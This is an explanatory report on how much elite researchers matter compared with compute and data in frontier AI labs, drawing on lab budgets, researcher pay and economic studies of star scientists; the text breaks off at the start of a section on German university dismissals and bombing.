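# How much elite researchers matter compared with compute and data in frontier AI

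## The question and the three inputs

Frontier AI models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. They can write software, answer scientific questions and hold a conversation. Only a few companies, called frontier labs, build them. Three inputs go into the work. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which ones to test. Compute, short for computing power, is the arithmetic that chips carry out, measured in operations, in chips or in the money the chips cost. Data is the text, images and other examples that a model learns from.

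Companies and governments disagree about which input decides who leads in frontier AI. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, a policy that makes sense only if compute matters a great deal. In 2025 Meta focused on elite researchers instead, trying to hire individuals away from its rivals at enormous cost. Elite researchers are the small number of people whose choices of idea and experiment supposedly change a lab's results. There is no agreed test for who belongs in that group. Some studies use pay, and others use citations or papers at leading conferences.

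### How a frontier model is made

Work on a new model begins with experiments. A researcher has an idea, say a change to the model's design or a new way of filtering web pages. The lab trains a small model with the change and another without it, and compares them. It then runs larger, more expensive tests of the ideas that do well. Labs also use compute to generate artificial training data and to train models they never release.

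All of this is experimental compute, and it accounts for most spending on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only 9.6% went to the final training runs behind released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. These estimates are rough, since Denain and Wu had to assume chip prices and how busy the chips were. They also measure dollars rather than operations. Chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending. Still, final runs took a minority of the spending at all three companies, despite their very different sizes.

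The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, sets out which resources each of the later stages needs. Developers and data workers first collect raw data, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and harmful content and balance the topics, which can take a lot of labour. During pretraining, the model then works through billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it needs more data and compute than any other part of building the model.

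A pretrained model has learned a great deal but is not much use as an assistant until it goes through post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the main method, reinforcement learning, as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful. Reinforcement learning rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, as judged by people or by automatic checks, such as whether code runs correctly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates post-training as needing a moderate amount of compute and a lot of labour, although artificial data is reducing the labour. Since early 2025, post-training and letting models compute for longer before they answer have contributed more to capability gains than increasing model size.

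Compute is therefore used twice before a model reaches users, once in experiments and once in training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI that helps build its successors, treats these uses separately. In its framework, researchers, AI assistants and experimental compute together produce better methods, which combine with training compute and data to produce capability. Researchers contribute by finding methods, and they can't find many without compute to test them on.

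### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a lab needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled. The lab can use the gain to train an equally capable model with less compute or a more capable model with the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats these as two ways of measuring the same progress.

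Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, explains that better software acts like a larger compute budget. If a lab buys four times the compute and its researchers find methods three times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold. The new model should be about as capable as one trained with the old methods on twelve times the compute. Most estimates have efficiency growing severalfold each year, with wide uncertainty.

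A lab can work out its own efficiency gain from models it has already trained. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ operations and its 2026 model, using new methods, with three times as many. It looks at how the 2025 methods improve as compute grows and finds that they would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model. The new methods are therefore a little over three times as efficient. Together with the threefold rise in training compute, this increases effective compute tenfold (own calculation from Davidson's figures).

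One difficulty with crediting researchers for the efficiency half of this multiplication is that some methods pay off only at large scale. In another of Davidson's invented examples, one design change brings a gain of 1.1 times in a small training run and four times in a very large one. A lab that found the idea but lacked the chips would gain almost nothing from it.

The other difficulty is that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of model designs and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, while newer designs improved it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models. They also argue that design research contributed mainly by making very large training runs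 possible, which their test could not measure. Since people had to build the better data sets, the answer can also depend on whether that work counts as "data" or "talent".

### What "matters most" can mean

One way to read the question is to ask what would happen if an input disappeared. Without researchers, a lab would have nobody to design a model. Without chips it couldn't run one, and without data the model would have nothing to learn from. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers can't find out which of their ideas work without compute, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running on it. Every input is essential, so imagining each one removed can't rank them.

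Partial cuts are more informative. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. He estimated how much compute each had taken to develop and found that half could still have been developed under a very strict cap, such as eight high-end chips. However, this count gives every innovation equal weight, so it doesn't show whether the half possible under the cap was the more valuable half.

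A lab deciding whom to hire faces a different question, which is how much one more unit of an input adds while the others stay fixed. Economists call this the marginal product, and it can be tiny even for an input the lab cannot do without, such as researchers. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives a made-up example in which a lab can run only ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets useful insights from two of them, and a superstar gets insights from three. Hiring more of the very good ones barely helps, because the example assumes they all think alike and arrive at the same two insights. The example also illustrates what people in the field call research taste, which is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth the compute.

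Elasticity expresses the same idea in percentages. It is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Tadepalli borrows a simple model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the elasticity of software progress is 0.55 for research labour, human or AI, and 0.45 for research compute. If a lab's research labour consists of 1,000 equally good people, adding ten is a 1% increase and speeds progress up by about half a per cent, while removing all 1,000 stops progress. Doubling the staff alone would speed progress up by about 46%, doubling the compute alone by about 37%, and doubling both by 100% (own calculations from the two elasticities). Nobody has measured these responses well. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at the labs how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

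How the inputs combine matters as much as what each one adds. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can readily make up for less of the other, and complements if each is worth little without the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Greenblatt's model assumes it is exactly 1. The evidence doesn't settle whether labs' inputs are substitutes or complements. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fits two models to the same data and finds that labour and compute are substitutes in one and complements in the other.

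An input can explain why one lab is ahead of another only if the labs differ in it. If two labs have equally able researchers and one has ten times the chips, compute explains the gap between them, however much both depend on their people. The causes of a gap between real labs are harder to identify because the inputs are correlated. Labs with a lot of compute also tend to pay more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice what their counterparts at DeepSeek do, even after adjusting for living costs.

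Researchers and compute affect the gap between countries differently from the gap between companies. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta changes the balance between those companies but not the American total. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, argues that a country with far fewer chips can still gather enough for one flagship model, but can keep fewer companies at the frontier, run a narrower range of experiments and serve fewer users. A country might therefore match its rival's best model while having about a tenth of the compute, the share RAND estimated for China that spring. Whether it has caught up depends on whether leading means having the best model or also having more frontier companies, experiments and users.

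The answer also depends on the time horizon. Over a few months, a lab is mostly limited to the staff and data centres it has, though it can change how it uses them. Over several years, it can build and recruit. Epoch AI's essay on labs with little compute makes a similar distinction for China, predicting little narrowing of the gap within two or three years and leaving the longer run open.

### Three rival answers

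The argument that compute is decisive comes from the same essay, which considers how a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute might make up the difference. It could invent better methods, but the richer labs also have excellent researchers, probably the best. It could copy its rivals, but they could copy it too. The most promising route looks like distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could reduce the compute needed several-fold, but doubts that it could do so ten-fold. Only a method that helps the smaller lab more than its rivals would narrow the gap. The essay acknowledges that the evidence behind the guess is thin, and a big enough breakthrough could overturn it.

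Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has acted on the belief that talent decides. Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* (2025) reports that he offered one researcher, Andrew Tulloch, a package that the Wall Street Journal valued at up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Tulloch had not accepted at the time. The best argument for such offers is the one about the ten experiments. If a lab can't run everything, good judgement about what to run is very valuable, and no number of lesser researchers can replace it. That argument depends on compute being scarce. A huge salary also doesn't prove a huge difference in ability. Epoch AI's essay on superstars points out that small differences in skill can produce large differences in pay when one person's work reaches an enormous market, and ChatGPT alone had almost a billion users.

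On the third view, neither input gives a lasting lead, because know-how spreads too quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best openly available models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. A company would therefore struggle to hold a market advantage at any fixed level of capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. But matching an existing level is easier than going past it. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it can't push the frontier forward by itself. Followers could therefore remain a year behind, and a large part of the disagreement is about how much that year is worth.

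The three views partly answer different questions, so the evidence has to come in a certain order. This report starts with the value of talent, judged from labs' pay and budgets and from economists' studies of star scientists in other fields. It then covers the value of more compute and data, and how far good researchers can make up for missing chips. After that it looks at how fast know-how spreads, which determines how long any advantage lasts. Labs that had talent but little compute, or the reverse, provide a test of these estimates, and AI systems that do research complicate all of them. Forecasts about the United States and China depend on all of these steps, as do judgements about visas, limits on researchers' movement and the sharing of knowledge.

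## Reading researchers' pay and labs' budgets

Companies' spending is indirect evidence of what they believe each input is worth. A lab that pays one person $30 million a year presumably expects to get more than that back, and a lab that spends three times as much on chips as on staff has made a judgement about the value of both. But pay also depends on how many other companies are bidding, and company budgets cover many people and chips that have nothing to do with research.

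### What AI researchers earn

Epoch AI's May 2026 essay on superstars gives rough estimates of annual pay at each level. A postdoc, a temporary research job after a doctorate, pays about $50,000. Most researchers at frontier labs earn around a million dollars, and the superstars, who are the best paid, earn over $30 million, about 600 times as much as a postdoc (own calculation). The superstar figure is the least certain because it comes from news reports.

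In 2025 Meta allegedly offered even larger packages, of $100 million, to researchers at OpenAI, and the package for Tulloch was many times larger. These totals are hard to compare with salaries because they can cover several years and usually depend on the person staying. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, mentions a researcher who left Meta in September 2026, one year after being recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

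High pay now extends far beyond a few star researchers. Kabir puts Anthropic's average staff cost in the third quarter of 2026 at $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.3 million a year, including employees who do no research. Much of the cost is stock. *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.9 billion more on stock for staff in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and $510 million more on cash pay.

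*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), a University of Chicago working paper, links publication records to US Census Bureau records of jobs and earnings. It follows 42,000 AI researchers, defined as people who had published more in AI than in any other field, from 2001 to 2021. Over that period, earnings at the 99th percentile rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. The gap between the two grew about fivefold, while the equivalent gap for scientists in all fields grew by 75%. The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

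Akcigit and colleagues also compared AI researchers who left universities for industry with those of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. Because both groups changed jobs, the comparison removes some of the difference between people who move and people who stay. Three years after the move, the earnings of those who went to industry had risen by 63% relative to those who stayed in academia. Among scientists in general, the gain was 23%. The AI researchers who went to industry also wrote about 65% fewer papers a year and obtained about six times as many patents.

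The 63% is measured against researchers' own earlier pay. Changing employer doesn't make them 63% more able, so much of the gap between university and company pay must come from what a company can earn from their work. Selection could still explain some of the gap if companies make offers to academics whose careers are about to take off, but Akcigit and colleagues found no sign that the two groups were on different paths before the move.

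The study provides little evidence about frontier labs. Its records end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and it counts nearly every employer outside higher education as industry. It also leaves out stock options that employees had not yet exercised, so it probably understates pay at the top.

### Why a pay gap can exceed an ability gap

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in ability can produce large differences in pay, which he called the superstar effect. It requires that one person's work can reach a very large market and that buyers cannot replace one excellent person with several good ones. Acting fits both conditions better than truck driving does. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times the median for the profession, while a truck driver at the 90th percentile earns 1.4 times, according to figures that Epoch AI took from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

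Suppose an AI lab needs one person to decide what goes into its next large training run. One candidate would produce a model that earns $10 billion, and another would produce a model that earns 1% more, or $10.1 billion. The lab should be willing to pay the better candidate up to $100 million extra. If the other candidate would have been paid $1 million, the better one could be paid about 100 times as much, even though their results differ by only 1%. At a company whose model earned $10 million, the same 1% would be worth only $100,000.

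The better candidate gets that money only if other labs are bidding and few people are equally good. If superstars were common, one more would add little and none would be paid so much. Epoch AI illustrates this with a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers of equal quality search the same pool of ideas independently, so each additional researcher is worth less than the one before. If each finds a third of the ideas that remain, the first finds 30 out of 90, the second finds 20 and the third finds about 13 (own example).

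It is much less certain that AI research meets Rosen's other condition, that several good people can't replace one excellent person. Epoch AI's case rests on the example of the ten experiments, in which very good researchers all find the same two insights and a superstar finds three. If each very good researcher instead got insights from two experiments at random, a pair of them would get insights from 3.6 of the ten on average (own calculation), and the lab would do better with the pair than with the superstar. The argument for enormous pay therefore depends on how often good researchers find the same insights, which nobody has measured inside a frontier lab.

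Even in Epoch AI's version, the superstar is only 1.5 times as productive as the very good researcher. But a lab might pay the superstar ten or thirty times as much because nobody else can supply the third insight.

### What else a large offer buys

Some of the money pays for things other than ability, such as a recruit's knowledge of experiments that the new employer hasn't run, including failed ones. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that about 90% of it, or $4.5 billion, went to work other than the final training runs. If a recruit's knowledge saved a rival 1% of similar spending, it would be worth $45 million (own calculation). The knowledge loses value as the experiments go out of date, and moving it between labs adds nothing to what the field as a whole knows.

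Many of the best-paid researchers also run teams. Epoch AI gives the example of Noam Brown, a well-known OpenAI researcher who has described himself as a manager there. When a manager's decisions affect the work of a hundred people, their pay reflects that effect, which is hard to separate from the value of their own research.

Labs also see themselves as in a race. Epoch AI suggests that automating a large part of human work could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year to the winner. If the prize were $10 trillion, raising a lab's chance of winning by one in 100,000 would make a hire worth $100 million (own calculation). Hiring from a rival also weakens the rival, so a lab could rationally pay more for a researcher than that person's work is worth to it. Epoch AI compares this to high-frequency traders spending huge sums to trade a fraction of a second faster, with almost no benefit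 to society.

All three motives make pay a poor measure of how much a researcher speeds up progress in AI overall. They better explain why labs bid against each other.

### How unequal scientific productivity is

Elite researchers may still be much better than their colleagues. There is evidence, independent of market pay, that scientists differ enormously in how much they produce.

Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, used a survey in which professors at about 150 US institutions considered hypothetical deals, such as an extra $1 million of guaranteed research funding over five years in return for a lower salary, and gave the lowest salary they would accept. The median professor would give up about 10 cents of salary for each extra dollar of funding. A professor willing to give up a lot of salary for funding presumably expects to achieve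 a lot with it, so Bertolotti and colleagues used a model of how professors weigh salary, research and free time to work out how productive each one believed themselves to be.

Within broad fields, a researcher at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. After adjusting for narrower fields and other differences, the ratio was still about 29. The equivalent ratio for manufacturing firms is usually between 1.5 and 5. Professors with higher estimated productivity had also published more and received more citations.

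There are good reasons to discount these figures. They measure what professors believe about themselves, and the deals were hypothetical. The method can't separate talent from advantages a successful scientist has accumulated, such as a good laboratory or a famous name. Bertolotti and colleagues treat their results as plausible upper bounds. Professors across academic science may also differ from AI researchers at companies.

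The ratio of 29 also matters little to a frontier lab, which chooses between very good researchers and slightly better ones, not between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Bertolotti and colleagues found that productivity near the top follows a power law, so the number of researchers above a given level falls by a constant factor each time that level doubles. Their estimated exponents are about 2 to 3, which puts the factor between four and eight. On those figures, compared with a researcher who just makes the top 10%, one who just makes the top 1% is two to three times as productive, and one who just makes the top 0.1% is five to ten times as productive (own calculations).

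A superstar researcher could be several times as productive as a typical colleague at a frontier lab. If the colleague is also in the top 1%, the superstar is two or three times as productive. Pay within frontier labs differs by well over tenfold, so ability probably explains part of the gap and the superstar effect much of the rest.

### Turning a budget into elasticities

Individual pay is weak evidence of how much researchers matter compared with compute, but a lab's whole budget is better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard economic result that if a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity.

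Suppose a lab spends $100 million a year on researchers and $200 million on experimental compute. If the last million spent on researchers produced more than the last million spent on compute, the lab could get more research for the same money by moving a million from compute to researchers. A lab that minimises its costs keeps adjusting until the last million spent on each produces the same amount of research. At that point, 1% more researchers costs $1 million and 1% more compute costs $2 million, so the extra compute produces twice as much. If 1% more of both inputs produces 1% more research effort, researchers account for a third of that gain and compute for two thirds, which are also their shares of the budget.

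Let R be research effort, X the quantity of an input and p its price. Minimising costs makes p proportional to the input's marginal product, ∂R/∂X. The input's share of spending, pX divided by the total, then equals (∂R/∂X) × (X/R), which is the elasticity of R with respect to X.

If staff account for one third of research spending, 10% more researchers produce about 3% more research effort, and 10% more compute produces 6% to 7% more. Research effort is an index of the work a lab does. The lab's methods may not improve in proportion to it, because new ideas may become harder to find.

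An elasticity of one third is lower than the 0.55 that Greenblatt's model assumes for research labour. But his figure includes AI labour as well as human labour, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much labs spend running AI systems for their own research. There are also hardly any estimates of what labs spend on data, so the method can't yet produce an elasticity for data.

### What labs spend on staff and compute

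The one-third figure, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, comes from Ben Cottier and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. Labs have become much larger since then. The best newer evidence is Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed with US regulators on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public, and an amendment it filed a week later.

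Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel and $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reports. Staff accounted for 26% of the total. In the third quarter, it spent $1.7 billion on staff and $9.863 billion on compute, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. The staff share fell to about 15% (own calculations for both shares).

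Researchers can hardly have become that much less important in three months. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter included $5 billion of short-term capacity at higher prices. Without it, the staff share would have been 26% again (own calculation). This adjustment is crude, because Anthropic presumably needed some of that capacity and would have had to get it elsewhere. But the drop shows how sensitive these shares are to temporary chip shortages.

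Both shares also include spending outside research. Anthropic's compute spending includes the cost of running Claude for paying customers, and its staff costs include sales and administration. According to a chart in R&D World, a trade publication, Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on R&D in the first half of 2026. Even if every employee had worked on research, staff would have accounted for at most 32% of that. If research staff made up 60% of staff costs, their share of R&D spending would have been about 19% (own calculations; the 60% is a guess).

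The one-third estimate therefore looks like an upper limit for Anthropic in 2026, and between a fifth and a third is more likely. Under the cost-share rule, 10% more researchers would give Anthropic between 2% and 3% more research effort. Anthropic is only one lab, and its spending may not have stabilized yet, since its headcount grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026.

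### Where the cost-share rule breaks down

The rule assumes that labs know what each input is worth. Cunningham and colleagues note that if labs don't know, their spending reflects only what they believe. Epoch AI suggests that labs might misjudge how much researcher quality matters. Meta may have judged the superstar effect correctly when it made its 2025 offers, or it may have made an expensive mistake, and the offers alone aren't enough to tell which.

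Labs also can't rebalance their budgets as freely as the rule requires. According to Sacra, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, some running to 2045. With contracts like these, a lab's spending this year may reflect a judgement it made several years ago. If a lab has to raise the pay of its existing stars to attract one more, the new recruit costs more than their salary, and the lab will stop hiring before the last recruit's contribution falls to that salary. Researchers' share of spending then understates their elasticity. Paying for trade secrets, or to weaken a rival, biases the share upward.

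Even an accurate share applies only to small changes. The table below shows how research effort changes when a lab adds researchers but keeps the same compute. It assumes that staff start with a third of the budget and uses a standard formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (own calculations).

| Elasticity of substitution | 10% more researchers | Twice as many | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
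| 0.5 (complements) | 3.1% | 20% | 43% |
| 1 | 3.2% | 26% | 115% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 3.3% | 30% | 196% |

A 10% increase produces almost the same gain in all three cases. The gain from a tenfold increase is more than four times as large if researchers and compute are substitutes as if they are complements. We can't tell from a lab's budget which case applies to it, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates don't settle the question.

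The share describes a lab's average staff, which is the most serious problem with using it to judge elite researchers. Suppose 20 people at Anthropic each cost $30 million a year, for a total of $600 million, or about 3% of the company's R&D spending at the rate of the first half of 2026. The rule would then imply that hiring two more of them, a 10% increase, would raise research effort by about 0.3% (own calculation, with an invented number of stars). That is a lot for two people, but the lab would get the same increase by spending the $60 million on chips, because the rule assumes that the last dollar buys the same amount of research everywhere.

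The calculation does not measure what the lab would lose if all 20 left. In the example of the ten experiments, the first superstar raises the number of insights from two to three, and another superstar with the same insights adds nothing. A lab that already had one superstar would pay little for the next, so its budget would make superstars look unimportant even though it would lose a third of its insights if its only superstar left.

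## Estimating what a star scientist adds to other people's work

Elite researchers may be valuable partly because they improve their colleagues' work, but the size of that effect can't be measured from a lab's budget. Comparing the output of scientists who work with stars to that of scientists who don't doesn't isolate the effect, because stars choose universities with more money and better students, and they choose able people to work with. In one study of American life scientists, 28% of stars' coauthors were themselves in the elite group, which made up only about 5% of the field. Those coauthors would probably have produced a lot without the star.

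Economists look for events that add or remove a star for reasons unrelated to how well the research was going, such as a sudden death, an expulsion or the collapse of a country. They compare the change in output among the people affected with the change among similar people who were not. If a dead star's collaborators go from ten papers a year to nine, while similar scientists go from ten to ten and a half, the estimated effect is a loss of one and a half papers a year. Almost all of this research is about universities and patents in older sciences, so applying it to AI labs requires caution.

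### What collaborators lose when a star dies

The best-known study of this kind, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008), measures how coauthors' output changes after a star scientist dies. Azoulay and colleagues identified 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States by criteria such as citations, research funding, patents and prizes. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. On average, these 112 had published about 140 papers and worked with 47 other members of American medical faculties. The study followed 5,267 of these coauthors and paired nearly all of them with a similar scientist whose star collaborator had lived. It measured output by counting papers, with more weight given to those in frequently cited journals.

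After the star's death, the coauthors' output fell by 8.2% relative to the comparison group. Some of that loss was papers they would have written with the star, but their output without the star also fell, by about 5%. The decline took three to four years to become statistically clear and showed no sign of reversing. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the coauthors took time to use up the star's last ideas, and that some may have felt the loss only when they next applied for a grant, since grants ran for three to five years.

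The stars seem to have helped their coauthors more through ideas than through favours. The quarter of coauthors whose research topics were closest to the star's lost about 17% of their output, compared with 6% for the rest. Coauthors of the most highly cited stars lost about 11%, while those of other stars lost about 3%, which is too small to distinguish from zero (own calculations from the published coefficients). Coauthors did no worse if they worked at the star's institution or if the star had connections to the committees that award grants. The differences between these groups are imprecise, so the 5% to 8% average loss is more reliable than any of them.

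Across 47 coauthors, a loss of that size adds up to the entire output of two to four of them (own calculation, assuming the coauthors are equally productive). The star's own output is lost as well.

Azoulay and colleagues expected the death of an ordinary coauthor to do much less damage. Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell partly tested this in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), using American tax and patent records to follow people whose co-inventors died early. Most of the dead inventors were not stars. Eight years later, the survivors' citation-weighted patent counts were still about 15% lower and their earnings about 4% lower. The damage was concentrated in close-knit teams. Patents and papers are different measures, so the 15% can't be compared directly with the 8%. Still, part of what looks like a star effect may be the effect of losing any long-standing partner.

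### What happens to the star's field

Stars also affect people other than their collaborators. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied everyone else working on the same subjects. They used a larger group of 452 stars who died between 1975 and 2003, some suddenly and some after an illness. Using software that compares the wording and keywords of papers, they identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these stars had been working, and compared them with similar subfields whose stars were still alive.

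After a star scientist died, collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the star's subfields, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. After five years, the rise was large enough to make up for the fall. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers in these subfields, so total output could rise slightly despite the large drop in theirs. Weighting the two changes by those shares gives an increase of about 5% (own calculation), close to the 5.2% that Azoulay and colleagues estimated directly. Their estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

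Most of the new papers came from outsiders who had done little or no work in the subfield. They worked on its main questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. The increase was greatest among papers that became very highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had deliberately kept these people out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars had sat on the US government's health research funding panels, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The increase was larger after the death of an especially eminent star, and smaller where the star's collaborators still controlled much of the funding.

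This does not show that science gains from losing its best people. The outsiders did not write more papers in total, so their new work replaced work they would have done in other fields. The comparison also starts near the end of each star's career, so it leaves out whatever the star had done to build up the subject. The equivalent in a frontier lab would be the departure of a famous researcher whose preferred approach gets most of the attention. Close colleagues would lose ideas, and people who favor other approaches would have more room to try them.

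### What happens when stars arrive

The evidence on what happens when scientists arrive, which is the relevant case for hiring, is more mixed. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) studied what happened when Soviet mathematicians could suddenly move to the West. Soviet and Western mathematicians had been largely cut off from each other for decades and had specialised in different subjects. About 1,050 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States, where they joined roughly 29,400 established American mathematicians. The new arrivals published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, four times as many as the Americans.

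Soviet mathematicians brought knowledge that Americans lacked. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the New York Times in 1990 that he had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and that nobody in America could help. He said he then asked a Soviet visitor, who knew about work on similar problems. If such exchanges had been the main effect, Americans working in the subjects where the Soviets were strong should have gained most.

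Borjas and Doran found instead that Americans published less the more closely their earlier research matched the Soviet mix of subjects. An American whose mix matched perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year after 1992 than one whose mix had nothing in common with it. Over 17 years, that is 2.2 papers, or about a third of the average American's output. A perfect match is an extreme case. Among the ten most prolific Americans, the highest correlation was 0.63, at which the loss would be about a fifth (own calculation). Americans who competed directly with the Soviets also became less likely to write a very highly cited paper and more likely to move to a weaker university or stop publishing.

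Soviet émigrés displaced some of the work of American mathematicians, an effect economists call crowding out. The two groups competed for a limited number of university jobs, limited journal space and the limited time leading mathematicians had to read papers. The unemployment rate among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12% in 1991. A good paper by an American might go unread because a better one by an émigré was competing for the same readers. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the drop in American output, so total output did not rise much.

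Another group of refugees seems to have had the opposite effect. *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compared American patenting in the research fields of chemists who fled Nazi Germany and Austria with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. The comparison covered 166 patent categories, according to a Cato Institute brief on the research. Patents by American inventors rose 31% in the émigrés' fields after 1933. NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014) reports that the increase lasted into the 1950s.

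The émigrés might have gone into fields that were about to grow anyway. To account for this, Moser and colleagues predicted each émigré's field from their work before 1933, when the émigrés could not have known which American industries would expand. The effect remained substantial.

The chemists succeeded and the mathematicians lost out because chemistry had more room for newcomers. The 31% increase covers everyone who patented in the field, and it came from new researchers who entered it, not from existing inventors becoming more productive. Borjas and Doran measured only established mathematicians, and they too found no gain on average. An American who took up an émigré's branch of chemistry needed an employer and a patent, and the chemical industry could supply both in growing numbers, whereas a young mathematician needed one of a nearly fixed number of university posts.

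Existing researchers benefit mainly through direct collaboration. In *Which Peers Matter?* (2015), Borjas and Doran studied the mathematicians who stayed behind when others left the Soviet Union. They found strong competition among people working on the same ideas, but some benefits from joint work with excellent researchers. This fits the evidence from the deaths of star scientists, after which coauthors' output fell but rivals' did not.

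### Whether a star improves a whole department

*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) tested whether star scientists make their colleagues more productive, using the Nazi government's expulsion of Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities, which began in 1933. Some departments lost several leading scientists while others lost nobody. The paper tracked the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed, using data from 1925 to 1938. Those whose departments had lost excellent colleagues did not become less productive than those whose departments had lost none.

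An earlier version of *Peer Effects in Science* found that proximity did matter to PhD students, for whom the quality of a department's faculty was very important. It also found that professors' output depended strongly on the quality of their co-authors, wherever they worked. The co-author result deserves less weight than the others because the published abstract does not repeat it, though it agrees with the evidence from deaths in American medicine.

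A star can improve a department by attracting better recruits, even without making existing colleagues better. *How stars matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) studied departments of evolutionary biology that hired a star. Existing members as a whole did not become more productive, because gains among people working in areas related to the star's offset losses among the rest. The main benefit was that the department's later recruits were better. Much of this benefit may be offset by losses at other universities, because a recruit who follows the star to one university no longer works at another.

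Enrico Moretti's *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021) suggests that location has some effect on inventors' productivity in industry. Moretti followed American inventors as they moved between cities and found that working in a cluster twice as large was associated with about 5% more patents a year. Because inventors might move when their careers are already taking off, he also examined Rochester, New York, where the decline of Kodak, the film company, roughly halved the local cluster. Inventors at other companies there became about 20% less productive. The general estimate implies a fall of 4% to 5% (own calculation), so the city's wider troubles probably explain much of the difference. Both estimates measure the effect of having many inventors nearby, so they are of little help in estimating what any one of them adds.

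Together, these studies suggest that a star's close collaborators produce somewhat more and that a star can draw new people into a subject or an institution. Established researchers who merely work nearby gain little, and those competing with the star for something scarce can lose a lot.

### Losing scientists compared with losing buildings

The nearest historical parallel to the choice between talent and compute also comes from Germany. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the loss of scientists through the dismissals with the loss of university buildings to Allied bombing in the Second World War. Neither loss depended on how well a department's research was going.

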